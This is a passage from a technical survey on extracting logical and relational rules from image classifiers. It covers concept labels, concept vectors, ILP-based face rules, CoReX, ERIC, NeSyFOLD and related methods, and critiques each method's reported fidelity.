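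Labelling CUB's 312 attributes on 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements, or more than 1,000 hours at one second each. The resulting labels are noisy. According to *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), each label came from a single crowdworker who was not a bird expert, and where one worker called a belly red, another might call it rufous (reddish-brown). To reduce this noise, the paper gave every photograph of a species the majority label for that species. If more than half of the crows were labelled "black wings", every crow received that label. The paper then kept only the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species.

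Voting removes some errors but introduces others. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the original ones for only about 82% of image-concept pairs, and only about 84% of those that annotators had marked as definite. Voting assigns a bird its species' leg colour even when its legs are out of sight, and if the males and females of a species look different, the less common plumage disappears from the labels. Voted labels are also circular for a surrogate. Every photograph of a species has the same list of attributes, so a list that belongs to only one species identifies it, and the rules become a lookup table.

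Broden is much broader. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled it from five existing labelled collections and used a program to add colour names for every pixel. The coverage is uneven. On average, a part such as "leg" appears in 854 images and a type of scene in 38. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) gives a minimum of ten images for any label. To merge the collections, Bau and colleagues ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", so users who need them must recover them from the outlines. They also warn that their method, which matches parts of a network to concepts, cannot recognise a concept that Broden lacks. A surrogate has the same limitation, because its rules cannot include a concept for which it has no symbol.

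Few applications have coverage close to Broden's, and researchers now deliberately leave out concepts when testing their methods. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a version of CUB that keeps all 200 species but only 22 of the 112 concepts. Vision-language models can now produce labels without human annotators, but people still have to check them.

### Rules over pixels and patches

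Because labels are expensive, some researchers have tried to extract global rules without named concepts. In *A Two-Step Rule-Extraction Technique for a CNN*, Bologna and Fossati (2020) first extracted rules from the final layers of a convolutional network, with conditions on how strongly the filters responded. For each rule, they then set up a new task of predicting from the image whether the rule applies, and extracted rules for that task whose conditions are thresholds on single pixels. Both steps round the inputs to a fixed set of levels, so class boundaries can only lie between two levels and there are a finite number of thresholds to try. They applied the method to handwritten digits and photographs of skin lesions.

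*Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) describes a later algorithm from the same line of work. The algorithm starts from one training image and repeatedly adds the threshold that increases fidelity the most, until it has a rule for that image. The global version does this for every training image, then keeps the rules that cover the most images until all of them are covered. The paper argues that such rules can predict a decision, while a heatmap can only describe it.

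In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues added larger units to these pixel conditions. They trained a small network to estimate the probability that an image belongs to each class from a patch of 7 by 7 or 8 by 8 pixels and its position. A second network then received the whole image and these probabilities, and the researchers extracted rules that reproduce the second network's output. They counted images that no rule covers as agreement with the network. The last column of the table leaves these images out.

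| Data set | Rules | Training images covered per rule | Fidelity | Test images with no rule | Fidelity without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,825 | 473 | 99.1% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| FER2013 (happy or other faces) | 7,277 | 23 | 91.5% | 16.0% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 22,233 | 6 | 76.6% | 24.4% | 69.0% |

The differences between the data sets fit the argument about moving objects. Boutay and colleagues point out that the digits and faces are usually centered and similar in size, so a fixed position nearly always shows the same thing. The animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 appear at many positions, angles and sizes, and they give this variation as the main reason for the large CIFAR-10 rule set. It has 22,233 rules, almost one for every two of the 50,000 training images. Each rule has only about four conditions and is easy to read on its own,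 but nobody could read them all to learn how the classifier behaves.

These rules are global, but the only names in them are those of the classes. In one rule for the digit 0, three conditions require that certain patches have a high enough probability of belonging to a 0, and a fourth requires one pixel to be dark. A reader learns that the image is a 0 because three parts of it look like parts of a 0, but learns nothing about a curve or an empty centre. The rules also describe a network built for this purpose rather than one already in use, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 (92.65%) was close to that of an ordinary network (92.87%).

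### Networks as sums of ANDs and ORs

A different approach describes a network by the combinations of image regions that affect its output. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, select ten regions of an image and run the network on every version in which some of them are hidden, 1,024 versions in all. To hide a region, they overwrite the corresponding activations in an early layer with a fixed value. They then fit the formula

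h(x′) = Σ_S a_S · [all regions in S are visible] + Σ_S b_S · [at least one region in S is visible].

Here x′ is a version of the image and S is a set of regions. Each bracket is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The weights a_S and b_S are the amounts that each AND or OR combination, which Zhang and colleagues call an interaction, adds to the network's score for the correct class. Unlike LIME's formula, this one can represent two regions that matter only together.

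Ten regions allow 2,048 interactions. With that many weights, the formula could match any 1,024 scores exactly, so a good fit alone would mean little. Zhang and colleagues found that few interactions matter. Across the image classifiers, language models and 3D-shape classifier they tested, the average number with a noticeable effect ranged from 10.2 to 79.1. When they kept only the 100 strongest, the formula still matched the network's scores with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. They also proved an upper bound on the number of noticeable interactions. The bound depends on how steadily and smoothly the network's average score rises as more regions become visible, and they reported that most inputs meet these conditions.

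This is strong evidence that a short formula can summarise how a network responds when parts of one image are hidden. But each formula describes only one image, so it is not a global surrogate. The ten regions are those with the highest activation among 25 blocks, so region 3 may contain an ear in one photograph and grass in another. The other 15 blocks always stay visible, so the formula cannot show their effect. As with LIME, hiding regions without moving them cannot show whether their arrangement matters. Zhang and colleagues add that AND and OR interactions are only one way to represent a network's behaviour and are not fully equivalent to the function it computes.

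They did test whether the same interactions recur in different images. For a network trained to detect eyeglasses, they listed the 100 most common interactions across 50 portraits. On average, this list contained 83.0% of the noticeable interactions in a portrait. That figure does not measure how often the list would predict the network's answer for a new face. To compare portraits, they first had to annotate nine parts in each one, including the forehead, nose and chin.

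## Can human-labelled concepts be read out of the classifier's layers?

An image classifier that outputs only labels such as "face" or "bedroom" may still contain enough information in its middle layers to locate a nose. If so, a small program can turn activations into predicates for any number of new images, and people need to label only the images used to train that program. Schwalbe calls this approach concept analysis. It links a concept from human language, such as "eye" or "bearded", to a direction or region in a layer's activation space.

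### Concept vectors

The small program is a concept detector, and it is usually just a weighted sum with a threshold. If v is a list of activations for some image, the detector for concept c returns "true" when

w_c · v > t_c.

The dot stands for multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The list of weights w_c is the concept vector, and t_c is the threshold. Suppose a layer has three filters, and the nose detector has weights 2, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 1. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 give 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the detector registers a nose.

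Researchers run labelled images through the classifier, without changing it, and record the activations. They then fit the weights and threshold that best separate images with the concept from images without it.

Schwalbe's definition requires the detector to be simple. A large network could learn to recognise noses from almost any encoding of an image, so its success would be little evidence of what the classifier has learned. A weighted sum can succeed only if the layer already largely separates noses from everything else. Concepts can also be compared through their vectors. In an example from Rabold and colleagues, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" should be close together and the one for "car" relatively far away.

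### TCAV and Net2Vec

Much of the later work builds on two methods from 2018. TCAV, by Been Kim and colleagues, treats all the activations of a layer as one long list. In VGG16, a widely used convolutional network, the last convolutional layer has 512 filters and a grid of 14 by 14 positions, so the list has 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 numbers, and the concept vector needs as many weights. TCAV tests whether a concept affects a class, for example whether the score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the "striped" vector.

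Net2Vec, by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, applies the same, much shorter vector at each position of the grid, with one weight per filter. The yes-or-no answers form a coarse map of where the concept is, called a mask, which a program can enlarge to the size of the image.

| | TCAV | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the detector | All activations of the layer | Activations of all filters at one position |
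| Weights for VGG16's last convolutional layer | 100,352 | 512 |
| Labels for training | "Nose: yes or no" for each image | Outlines of the noses |
| Output | One answer per image | One answer per position |

Relational rules need the positions of concepts in the image, which TCAV does not supply. Schwalbe notes that it is hard to locate a concept with a detector that gives one answer per image.

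Besides needing costly outlines, Net2Vec applies its detector to one grid position at a time. A single position may cover only part of a nose, so the detector may respond to a small local pattern such as a nostril. Schwalbe and a co-author later used windows of several neighbouring positions to give the detector more context.

### From masks to rules

In 2020, Rabold and colleagues combined detectors of this kind with ILP. Theirs is the method behind the position rules for faces mentioned in the section on symbolic inputs. It has five steps:

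1. Train detectors for eyes, nose and mouth. At each position, the detector has to predict whether the window around it lies over the part in question. A nose covers few positions, so a detector that always answered "no nose" would be right nearly everywhere. The training therefore rewards overlap between the predicted and the true area, and gives less weight to errors at single positions.
2. Turn the masks into positions. A mask may have several separate patches. The program keeps the largest patch for the nose and the mouth and the two largest for the eyes, and uses the midpoint of each patch as the part's position.
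3. Derive the relations `left_of` and `top_of` from the positions. The program omits `right_of` and `bottom_of` because they only repeat the same facts in reverse.
4. Write down the parts and relations as background knowledge, the list of facts from which an ILP program learns.
5. Learn rules with Aleph. The positive examples are images that the network labels as faces, whether or not it is right, and the negative examples are images that it rejects.

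To see how this works, take an invented image of 224 by 224 pixels, with rows numbered from the top. The detectors find these patches:

| Part | Columns | Rows | Midpoint (column, row) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye e1 | 68–92 | 84–98 | (80, 91) |
| Eye e2 | 132–156 | 84–98 | (144, 91) |
| Nose n1 | 98–126 | 112–140 | (112, 126) |
| Mouth m1 | 90–134 | 158–178 | (112, 168) |

The first eye is 32 pixels to the left of the nose and 35 pixels higher. Neither distance is more than double the other, so the eye counts as both `left_of` and `top_of` the nose. It is also 32 pixels to the left of the mouth, but 77 pixels higher. Since 77 is more than twice 32, it counts only as `top_of` the mouth. Working through all the pairs gives this background knowledge:

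```
contains(img1, e1).  isa(e1, eye).
contains(img1, e2).  isa(e2, eye).
contains(img1, n1).  isa(n1, nose).
contains(img1, m1).  isa(m1, mouth).
left_of(e1, e2).  left_of(e1, n1).  left_of(n1, e2).
top_of(e1, n1).   top_of(e2, n1).   top_of(n1, m1).
top_of(e1, m1).   top_of(e2, m1).
```

Aleph picks one positive example, such as this one, and builds the longest rule that its vocabulary allows for it, with variables in place of names like n1. It then looks for a shorter rule that uses only some of these conditions. According to Rabold, Aleph by default scores each candidate as the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones, and accepts a rule only if it covers no negative examples. It then sets aside the positive examples that the new rule covers and repeats the process with one of the rest. If it finds no suitable rule for an example, it stores the example itself.

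In the simplified face task from the previous section, with 50 faces and 50 scrambled images, the condition "the nose is above the mouth" would score about 32 (50 faces minus about 18 scrambled images). Adding the condition that another part is above the nose would raise the score to 50. Aleph learned this second rule for VGG16:

```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose),
           contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth), top_of(A, B),
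           contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
```

The invented image satisfies the rule with n1 as A, m1 as B and either eye as C. The rule doesn't require C to be an eye, but in these images only an eye can be above a nose that is itself above the mouth. If someone swapped the nose and the mouth, the fact `top_of(n1, m1)` would disappear from the list and the rule would no longer apply.

### The Picasso experiment

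Rabold and colleagues tested the method on their Picasso data set. They took portraits from FASSEG, the small collection of outlined faces, and covered the eyes, nose and mouth with a skin-like texture. Then they pasted in features from other portraits, either in the correct places or mixed up. They edited both kinds of image in the same way, so a network could not distinguish them by traces of the editing.

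They used three convolutional networks, AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, all already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They then trained the last layers of each network on 18,002 Picasso images.

For each concept, they used 452 Picasso images to train and validate the detectors and 48 to test them. Repeated training runs gave different concept vectors, so they scaled the vectors from 15 runs to equal length and averaged them. To score a detector, they divided the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. In the best layer for each concept, every score was above 0.22, and VGG16's eye detector reached 0.35.

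These scores are low, but the rules need only the midpoint of each part. A mask centred on the nose but 4.4 times as large would score 0.23 and still give the right position.

To learn the rules, Rabold and colleagues chose 50 images that the network labelled as faces and 50 that it rejected, taking those with outputs closest to 0.5 in each group. Images near this boundary between the two classes should show most precisely where it lies. However, the outputs of the chosen images ranged from 0 to 1. The networks must have been almost certain about nearly every image, so the selection probably contained many ordinary faces and few borderline cases.

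All the learned rules require a nose and a mouth, and the table lists their other conditions. The number of disagreements can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Network | Fidelity on 1,998 images | Disagreements | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.05% | 19 | Another part is above the nose, above the mouth and left of the nose |
| VGG16 | 99.60% | 8 | The nose is above the mouth, and another part is above the nose |
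| ResNeXt-50 | 99.75% | 5 | The same as for VGG16 |

AlexNet's rule doesn't compare the nose with the mouth. If the two were swapped in the invented image, the first eye would still be above both. The rule would reject the image only because the eye, 32 pixels to the left of the nose and 77 pixels higher, would no longer count as left of it. In a broader face, with the eye 40 pixels to the left, the rule would accept the swapped version. This may account for some of the 19 disagreements. It also makes the rule misleading, because a reader would not guess that "left of the nose" tests how low the nose is.

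### Weak points of the experiment

Rabold and colleagues learned the rules from 100 of the 1,998 test images that they later used to measure fidelity. They don't mention removing those 100 first, and the percentages suggest that they didn't. Eight disagreements among 1,998 images give 99.60%, but no whole number of disagreements among the remaining 1,898 gives that figure. This hardly affects the result, because even if all the disagreements were among those 1,898 images, fidelity on them would be between 99.0% and 99.7%.

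The design of the task matters much more. Only the arrangement of four known parts separates the two classes, and the researchers chose exactly those parts as concepts. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a relational rule when the right symbols are available, but not how to find those symbols when nobody knows in advance which concepts are relevant to the classifier. Missing concepts limit how closely the surrogate can match the classifier. The detectors also had the advantage of training on images from the task itself.

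The method assumes that every image contains exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes, so in a group photo it would still keep only one nose. Rabold and colleagues add that a concept must not vary much in size, and suggest separate detectors for nearby and distant faces. To allow for a varying number of parts, they propose limiting how many can occur within a small window instead of fixing the number for the whole image.

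The method reads only the parts out of the network. A program written by the researchers calculates `left_of` and `top_of` from the parts' midpoints, and no detector tests whether any layer represents "above". Rabold and colleagues chose these relations because the last layers of a network can encode them. They suggest future versions could learn relations from examples as functions of the network's activations.

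The detectors also worked best in fairly early layers. The best layer for eyes in VGG16 was convolutional layer 6 of 13, but training on the Picasso images had changed only the last two convolutional layers and the layers after them. The eye detector therefore relies on features that VGG16 had learned from ImageNet. It shows that information about eyes passes through the network, but neither the detector nor high fidelity shows that the decision about the face depends on that information.

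### Fewer labels

CME (concept-based model extraction) also starts from labelled concepts, and the set must be fixed in advance. According to *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), it works with many kinds of network and task. In two case studies, its developers examined which concepts a network had learned, how it used them, and which concepts could improve its predictions. None of these questions concerns how concepts are arranged in an image. The developers planned to reduce the labelling work by having the system select the most informative labels to collect.

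Rabold later tried to manage with very few labels on ordinary photographs. The network in his example distinguishes cats from dogs, and the aim is to explain its decision about one photograph of a cat:

1. The program selects 20 similar photographs.
2. Grad-CAM, the heatmap method described earlier, finds the ten most important patches in each.
3. The user looks at the patches in only four of the photographs and labels them "eye", "ear" or "whiskers", or discards them.
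4. The program learns to transform the activations so that patches with the same label move closer together.
5. In each of the other photographs, it looks for the position whose transformed activations best match each concept.

The user thus labels at most 40 patches, whereas the Picasso detectors needed outlines for hundreds of images. The transformation improved the average match only slightly, from 0.31 to 0.35 for eyes, from 0.33 to 0.34 for ears and from 0.25 to 0.29 for whiskers, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This method extends relational explanations to natural images, but each explanation is local.

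### CoReX and global rules for photographs

Rabold also co-authored *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024), another Bamberg paper. It describes CoReX, a "concept- and relation-based explainer" that learns relational rules for whole sets of photographs. Instead of training concept detectors, CoReX treats each filter in the network's last convolutional layer as a possible concept and leaves the naming until later.

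To find out which filters matter for an image, CoReX starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the network. The share that a unit i receives, called its relevance, is

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij ÷ Σ_k a_k w_kj) · R_j.

Here j runs over the units in the next layer, a_i is the activation of unit i, and w_ij is the weight of the connection from i to j. The sum over k adds up all the contributions to unit j. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 8, they receive relevances of 6 and 2. CoReX gets a separate heatmap for each filter by setting the relevance of all the other filters in the layer to zero and continuing back to the pixels.

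It then discards the least relevant filters, draws an outline around the highlighted region of each remaining one, and calculates relations between the outlines. There are more than 20 relations, including "overlaps" and "close to" as well as the directions. Each filter also has a sign that shows whether it counted for or against the class. Aleph then learns rules such as this one, in which people have already replaced the filter numbers with names:

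```
is_class(A) :- right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

In words, the image shows a teapot if a spout is to the right of a handle and both counted in favour of "teapot". This rule fits only teapots that face right. `top_of` has a similar problem when photographers tilt the camera, but they do that less often than they turn a teapot around.

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four tasks with two classes each. The table gives the results for images from the networks' training data. The last column counts only images that the network assigned to the first class in the row.

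| Task | Images | Fidelity | Filters in the rules | Images covered by the broadest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or scrambled face (Picasso) | 500 | 98.6% | 44 | 44 of 257 |
| Female or male (Adience portraits) | 400 | 100% | 10 | 152 of 202 |
| Teapot or vase (ImageNet) | 331 | 99.7% | 10 | 97 of 161 |
| Cancerous or healthy colon tissue (PathMNIST) | 496 | 100% | 6 | 213 of 250 |

The portraits come from everyday photographs with varied backgrounds and lighting, so CoReX has extended relational rules beyond staged images. But the fidelity figures are little evidence of how closely the rules would match the classifier on new photographs, because Finzel and colleagues appear to have measured fidelity on the same images from which Aleph learned the rules. They also used samples of test images, but learned a new set of rules from each sample.

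High scores are easy to get this way. When Aleph fails to generalise an example, it can store the example, which then counts as agreement. About 500 filters and 20 relations also give roughly five million possible conditions on a pair of filters, and some may fit a few hundred images by chance. Testing the rules from one sample on another would have been better.

The Picasso row shows that rules cover less without labelled concepts. When the symbols were "nose" and "mouth", a single rule reproduced nearly all of VGG16's decisions. With numbered filters, the broadest rule for the same type of network covers only 17% of the faces. Fidelity also depends on the rule learner. When Finzel and colleagues repeated the experiments with Popper, a newer ILP system, for up to 30 minutes per run, fidelity was only 85% to 89% on the Picasso images, although it stayed above 99% in most of the other experiments.

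They also tested whether the networks need the filters that appear in the rules. They first switched off the filters that CoReX had discarded, then those in the rules as well, and compared the networks' F1 scores, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. On the Picasso training images, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.30, and on the portraits from 0.99 to 0.94. For teapots and tissue it hardly changed, so those networks did not need the filters in the rules. Even the large drop is hard to interpret, because they did not compare it with the effect of switching off the same number of other relevant filters.

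Using CoReX, Finzel and colleagues grouped the portraits by the rules that covered them and found a small group in which one of the "concepts" was an artefact at the border of the image. They then excluded the artefact from Aleph's rules, which changed the surrogate but not the network. The new rules covered all the earlier examples except one portrait with the artefact.

They also ran a small comparison of heatmaps and rules for the same classifiers, which distinguished groups of sparrows and of blackbirds. Four people with experience in birdwatching or identifying species ranked heatmaps, rules in words, a combination of the two, and official species descriptions by usefulness. The four preferred the combination to heatmaps or rules alone. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, so the blackbird result is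 weak evidence.

Neither CoReX nor the 2020 method has been shown to work for a classifier with hundreds of classes. Finzel and colleagues say this research needs more data sets in which the class depends on relations between concepts and not just on their presence. ImageNet has few such cases, and the researchers chose teapots and vases because the two classes were likely to share parts but differ in how the parts are arranged.

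CoReX does not need concepts to be labelled in advance, but someone still has to work out what the filters respond to. One of the rules for the portraits is "female if concept 259 is above concept 496". To get a description such as "eyes above a smiling mouth", people have to examine the image regions where each filter was most relevant and decide what those regions have in common.

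## Can the network's own features serve as symbols?

CoReX learns rules over numbered filters before anyone names the filters. Townsend and colleagues had already done this in 2020 with ERIC. With this order, nobody has to guess in advance which concepts matter to the classifier, because the rule learner can draw on all the filters in a layer. People also have fewer filters to name, since most never appear in a rule.

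### ERIC

ERIC stands for "Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions". The relations are logical ones between filters, not spatial ones such as "above". ERIC binarizes each filter at its average activation, as described earlier, and trains a decision tree on the binary values. Like TREPAN's trees, this tree is trained to match the network's predictions rather than the true labels.

Townsend and colleagues trained VGG16 on photographs of three types of road scene at a time, chosen from desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. In all ten combinations, the rules were less accurate than the network on test images, by 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points and by about 10 on average. Each rule set had 25 to 36 rules, with 127 to 197 conditions in total, and used at most 56 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer.

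To name the filters in one rule set, Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images that activated each filter most strongly. Three filters responded mainly to street images, one to the walls in them, one to the cars and one to the crowds. The training labels do not make these distinctions. Other filters were harder to name. The images for filter 269 were mostly forest roads with something in the middle, such as a car, a lake or some planks, and the researchers settled on "TreesMisc".

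With names filled in, one rule reads "street if there is a crowd and no grass". This is a poor definition of a street, but the network had only been trained to tell streets from desert roads and forest roads. For a forest photograph with people and no grass, the network and the rule both returned "street". The rule therefore captures a mistake the classifier makes.

ERIC can also describe several layers, using rules that define each filter in terms of the filters in the previous layer. As Townsend and colleagues added layers, accuracy dropped and the number of conditions grew exponentially.

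### From filter maps to rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, kept this outline but changed the threshold, the rule learner and the way filters get their names. For each image, NeSyFOLD takes the activation map of a filter in the last convolutional layer, squares all its values, adds them up and takes the square root. The result is the norm of the map. Filter k counts as true if its norm is above

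θ_k = 0.6 × (mean norm of filter k) + 0.7 × (standard deviation of its norms),

where the mean and standard deviation come from the training images.

An invented example with three images and two filters shows the calculation:

| Image | Class | Norm, filter 12 | Norm, filter 47 | Filter 12 | Filter 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bathroom | 1 | 5 | false | true |
| B | Bedroom | 9 | 6 | true | true |
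| C | Bedroom | 2 | 1 | false | false |

Filters 12 and 47 both have a mean norm of 4. Their standard deviations are 3.56 and 2.16, so their thresholds are 4.89 and 3.91, respectively.

The last two columns go to FOLD-SE-M, a program that learns rules with exceptions, such as "it flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin". Suppose it looks for a rule for bathrooms:

1. It searches for a condition that covers bathrooms and avoids other rooms. "Filter 47 is true" covers image A but also image B. "Filter 12 is false" would do equally well, since it covers A and C. Suppose the program picks filter 47.
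2. Image B is now a false alarm. The program swaps the roles of the examples, so that B is what it wants to cover and A is what it wants to avoid, and searches again. "Filter 12 is true" separates them.
3. It stores this second condition as an exception to the first rule, under the name `ab1` (for "abnormal").

The result is

```
target(X, 'bathroom') :- 47(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- 12(X).
```

If filter 47 responds to mirrors and filter 12 to beds, the rule means "bathroom if there is a mirror and no bed".

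Two settings control how closely the rules follow the training images. The first limits how many images from the wrong class a main condition may cover for each image from the right class. This limit is 1 in the example and 0.8 in later experiments. The second sets a minimum number of images per rule, which prevents FOLD-SE-M from storing single examples, as Aleph can. The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first rule that applies determines the class.

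Binarization discards the size of the norm, so 5 and 6 in the example both become "true". The norm also reduces a whole map to one number, which loses the position of the mirror before any rule is learned. Because X always stands for the whole image, no rule can state that one part is above another. A correct face and a scrambled one could give the same row in the table.

### Naming filters by overlap

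Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming with ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have labelled every pixel by object. For each filter in the rules, the program selects the ten images for which the filter's map has the largest norm and enlarges the map to find the area it highlights. It then calculates each kind of object's share of the highlighted pixels and adds up the shares over the ten images. The filter is named after the top-scoring object and any other object whose score is within a chosen margin of the top score. With scores of 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers and a margin of 0.1, the name is "cabinets1_door1". The digits distinguish the filter from others with similar names.

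Bau and colleagues assembled the Broden data set for Network Dissection, a method that also compares a unit's strongest responses with labelled pixels. It scores the match by intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. Rabold and colleagues scored their detectors the same way. Padalkar and colleagues use the same term for their score, but they divide by the highlighted area alone. If a filter highlights 100 pixels, all on a wall of 5,000 pixels, the wall scores 1 with their formula and 0.02 with Network Dissection's. They can therefore name a filter after a large object even if the filter responds to only a small part of it.

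### How closely the rules match the network

The table lists fidelity first and then rule-set size, which is the total number of conditions in all the rules. The last two columns are for networks with special training.

| Task | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp | Class-specific filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom or bedroom | 89%, 52 | 93%, 28 | 93%, 12 | 98%, 5 |
| The same and kitchen | 82%, 118 | 85%, 49 | 87%, 16 | 95%, 7 |
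| Five kinds of room | 65%, 171 | 67%, 131 | 70%, 30 | 75%, 8 |
| Ten kinds of room | 39%, 208 | 46%, 131 | 49%, 65 | 63%, 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 73%, 626 | 75%, 418 | 85%, 99 | 95%, 43 |

NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter than ERIC's on every task and agree with the network slightly more often. Padalkar and colleagues took the ERIC figures from its developers' papers because the code is proprietary. They report an average fidelity of 78% for NeSyFOLD over seven tasks and 70% for ERIC over only five. On the five tasks in the table, NeSyFOLD averages 73%.

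Fidelity falls sharply as the number of room types rises. With ten room types, NeSyFOLD's rules disagree with the network more often than they agree, and they classify 42% of images correctly, compared with the network's 70%. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more classes need more filters, and that binarizing each filter loses information. The number of classes cannot be the only cause, since the rules do much better on 43 classes of traffic sign. The researchers think signs are easier for the filters to represent because they have clear outlines.

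Elite BackProp is an additional stage of training that rewards a small number of strongly active filters for each class. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, it shortened the rules by more than 60% on five of the seven tasks, and fidelity stayed about the same or rose. But the rules then describe the retrained network, so they are of limited help to a hospital that wants to audit a classifier it already uses.

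### Training filters to behave like symbols

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, went further and trained the filters to produce values close to 0 or 1. They assign a few filters to each class, five in most of the smaller tasks and twenty in the tasks with ten or 43 classes. For an image of a bedroom, the target is 1 for the bedroom filters and 0 for all the others. The program subtracts a threshold from each filter's norm, squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and penalises its distance from the target. Training minimises

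1 × (classification loss) + 5 × (distance from the targets).

Rounding the filters to true or false afterwards loses little, because they are already near one or the other.

Over seven tasks, this raised the rules' average accuracy from 78% (NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp) to 87% and their fidelity from 80% to 87%. The average number of conditions fell from 36 to 17. The networks were right 90% of the time with either kind of training.

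The best version assigned the filters to classes at random. Choosing the filters that already responded most strongly to each class gave almost the same accuracy (86%) but longer rules, with 24 conditions on average. A filter's earlier responses therefore seem to matter little, because the training gives it a new role.

A filter's target depends only on the class of the image, so a filter that perfectly meets its target for bedrooms is true for every bedroom and false for everything else, which makes it a bedroom detector. The lengths of the rule sets are consistent with this, with 43 conditions for 43 traffic signs and 8 for five kinds of room. Padalkar and colleagues show that the main bedroom filter highlights beds, the bathroom filter toilets and sinks, and the kitchen filter stoves and cabinets, but a bedroom detector would highlight beds too. If the filters have become class detectors,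 a rule such as "bedroom if filter 295" is easy to read but explains almost nothing, because the classification has already happened inside the network.

One variant dropped the classification loss. This reduced the network to guessing, with an average accuracy of 26%, but the rules were right 79% of the time and agreed with the network on only 24% of images. Padalkar and colleagues call this variant a stand-alone model that does not follow the network. Rules that copied the network could not be so much more accurate than it, so FOLD-SE-M must have learned them from the true labels, whereas ERIC learns its rules from the network's predictions.

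Some of the fidelity in this line of work therefore follows from accuracy alone. For bathrooms and bedrooms, the network classifies about 97% of images correctly and the rules about 98%, so they must agree on at least about 95%, even if they use entirely different evidence.

### Why vision transformers are harder

A vision transformer has no filters whose maps show where a pattern occurs. Attention mixes information from all the image patches, and the network usually collects a summary of the image in an extra list of numbers, the class token. In ViT-Base, a common version, the last layer predicts the class from the token's 768 entries. Information about a bed may be spread over many entries, and one entry may respond to a bed, a certain texture and something in the background. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* calls units that encode several unrelated concepts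 "polysemantic" and describes transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks.

Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, responded by changing the network. They removed its last layer and put a "sparse concept layer" of 128 units in its place, with outputs between 0 and 1. They trained the new model for 50 rounds with a loss that has three parts:

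- A contrastive loss pulls the outputs for images of the same class together and pushes those for different classes apart.
- An entropy loss, −[z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)] for an output z, is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. It makes the outputs nearly binary.
- A sparsity loss penalises every output above zero, so that few units are active for any image.

After training, they rounded the outputs at 0.5 and passed the table to FOLD-SE-M. On the same seven tasks as before, the rules classified an average of 98% of images correctly, compared with 92.86% for a standard transformer. The rule sets had about 12 conditions on average.

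Rules this much more accurate than the original network cannot be close copies of it. The gap is widest for the ten kinds of room, where the rules are 94% accurate and the standard transformer is 76% accurate. Both can be right on at most 76% of images and both wrong on at most 6%, so the rules' fidelity to the transformer cannot exceed 82%. Padalkar and Gupta compare only accuracy and do not claim that the rules imitate the transformer.

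The rules are the last layer of the modified transformer, so they don't copy it either. Without them, it has no class predictions to copy. The system is best described as a new classifier whose final step people can read. Its higher accuracy may not come from the rules, since the new model was also trained with a different loss. A fairer test would compare the rules with an ordinary output layer on the same 128 units.

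For bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, three rules reach 99% accuracy:

```
target(X, 'bedroom')  :- bed1(X).
target(X, 'bathroom') :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X).
target(X, 'kitchen')  :- refrigerator2(X).
```

The second rule makes sense only because the rules are applied in order. An image reaches it if the bed unit is false, and is then classified as a bathroom unless the kitchen unit is true. On its own, the rule would classify a beach as a bathroom. Padalkar and Gupta say that only the bed unit has a clear meaning, while the other two respond to mixed features and their names can mislead. They also write that training encourages each unit to become active mainly for one class. These units, like the class-specific filters, may therefore represent something closer to "bedroom" than to "bed".

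### Rules for a thousand classes

The tasks described so far had at most 43 classes. In *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025) extracted predicates from networks trained on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, without retraining the networks. Their method, VisionLogic, uses the activations that feed into the output layer. A unit's contribution to a class is its activation times its weight for that class.

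To set a unit's threshold, VisionLogic finds the class for which the unit usually contributes most. It then collects the images that the network correctly assigns to this class and for which this unit contributes more than any other unit. The threshold is the unit's lowest activation on these images. In networks whose activations can be negative, VisionLogic gives each unit a second predicate for strongly negative values.

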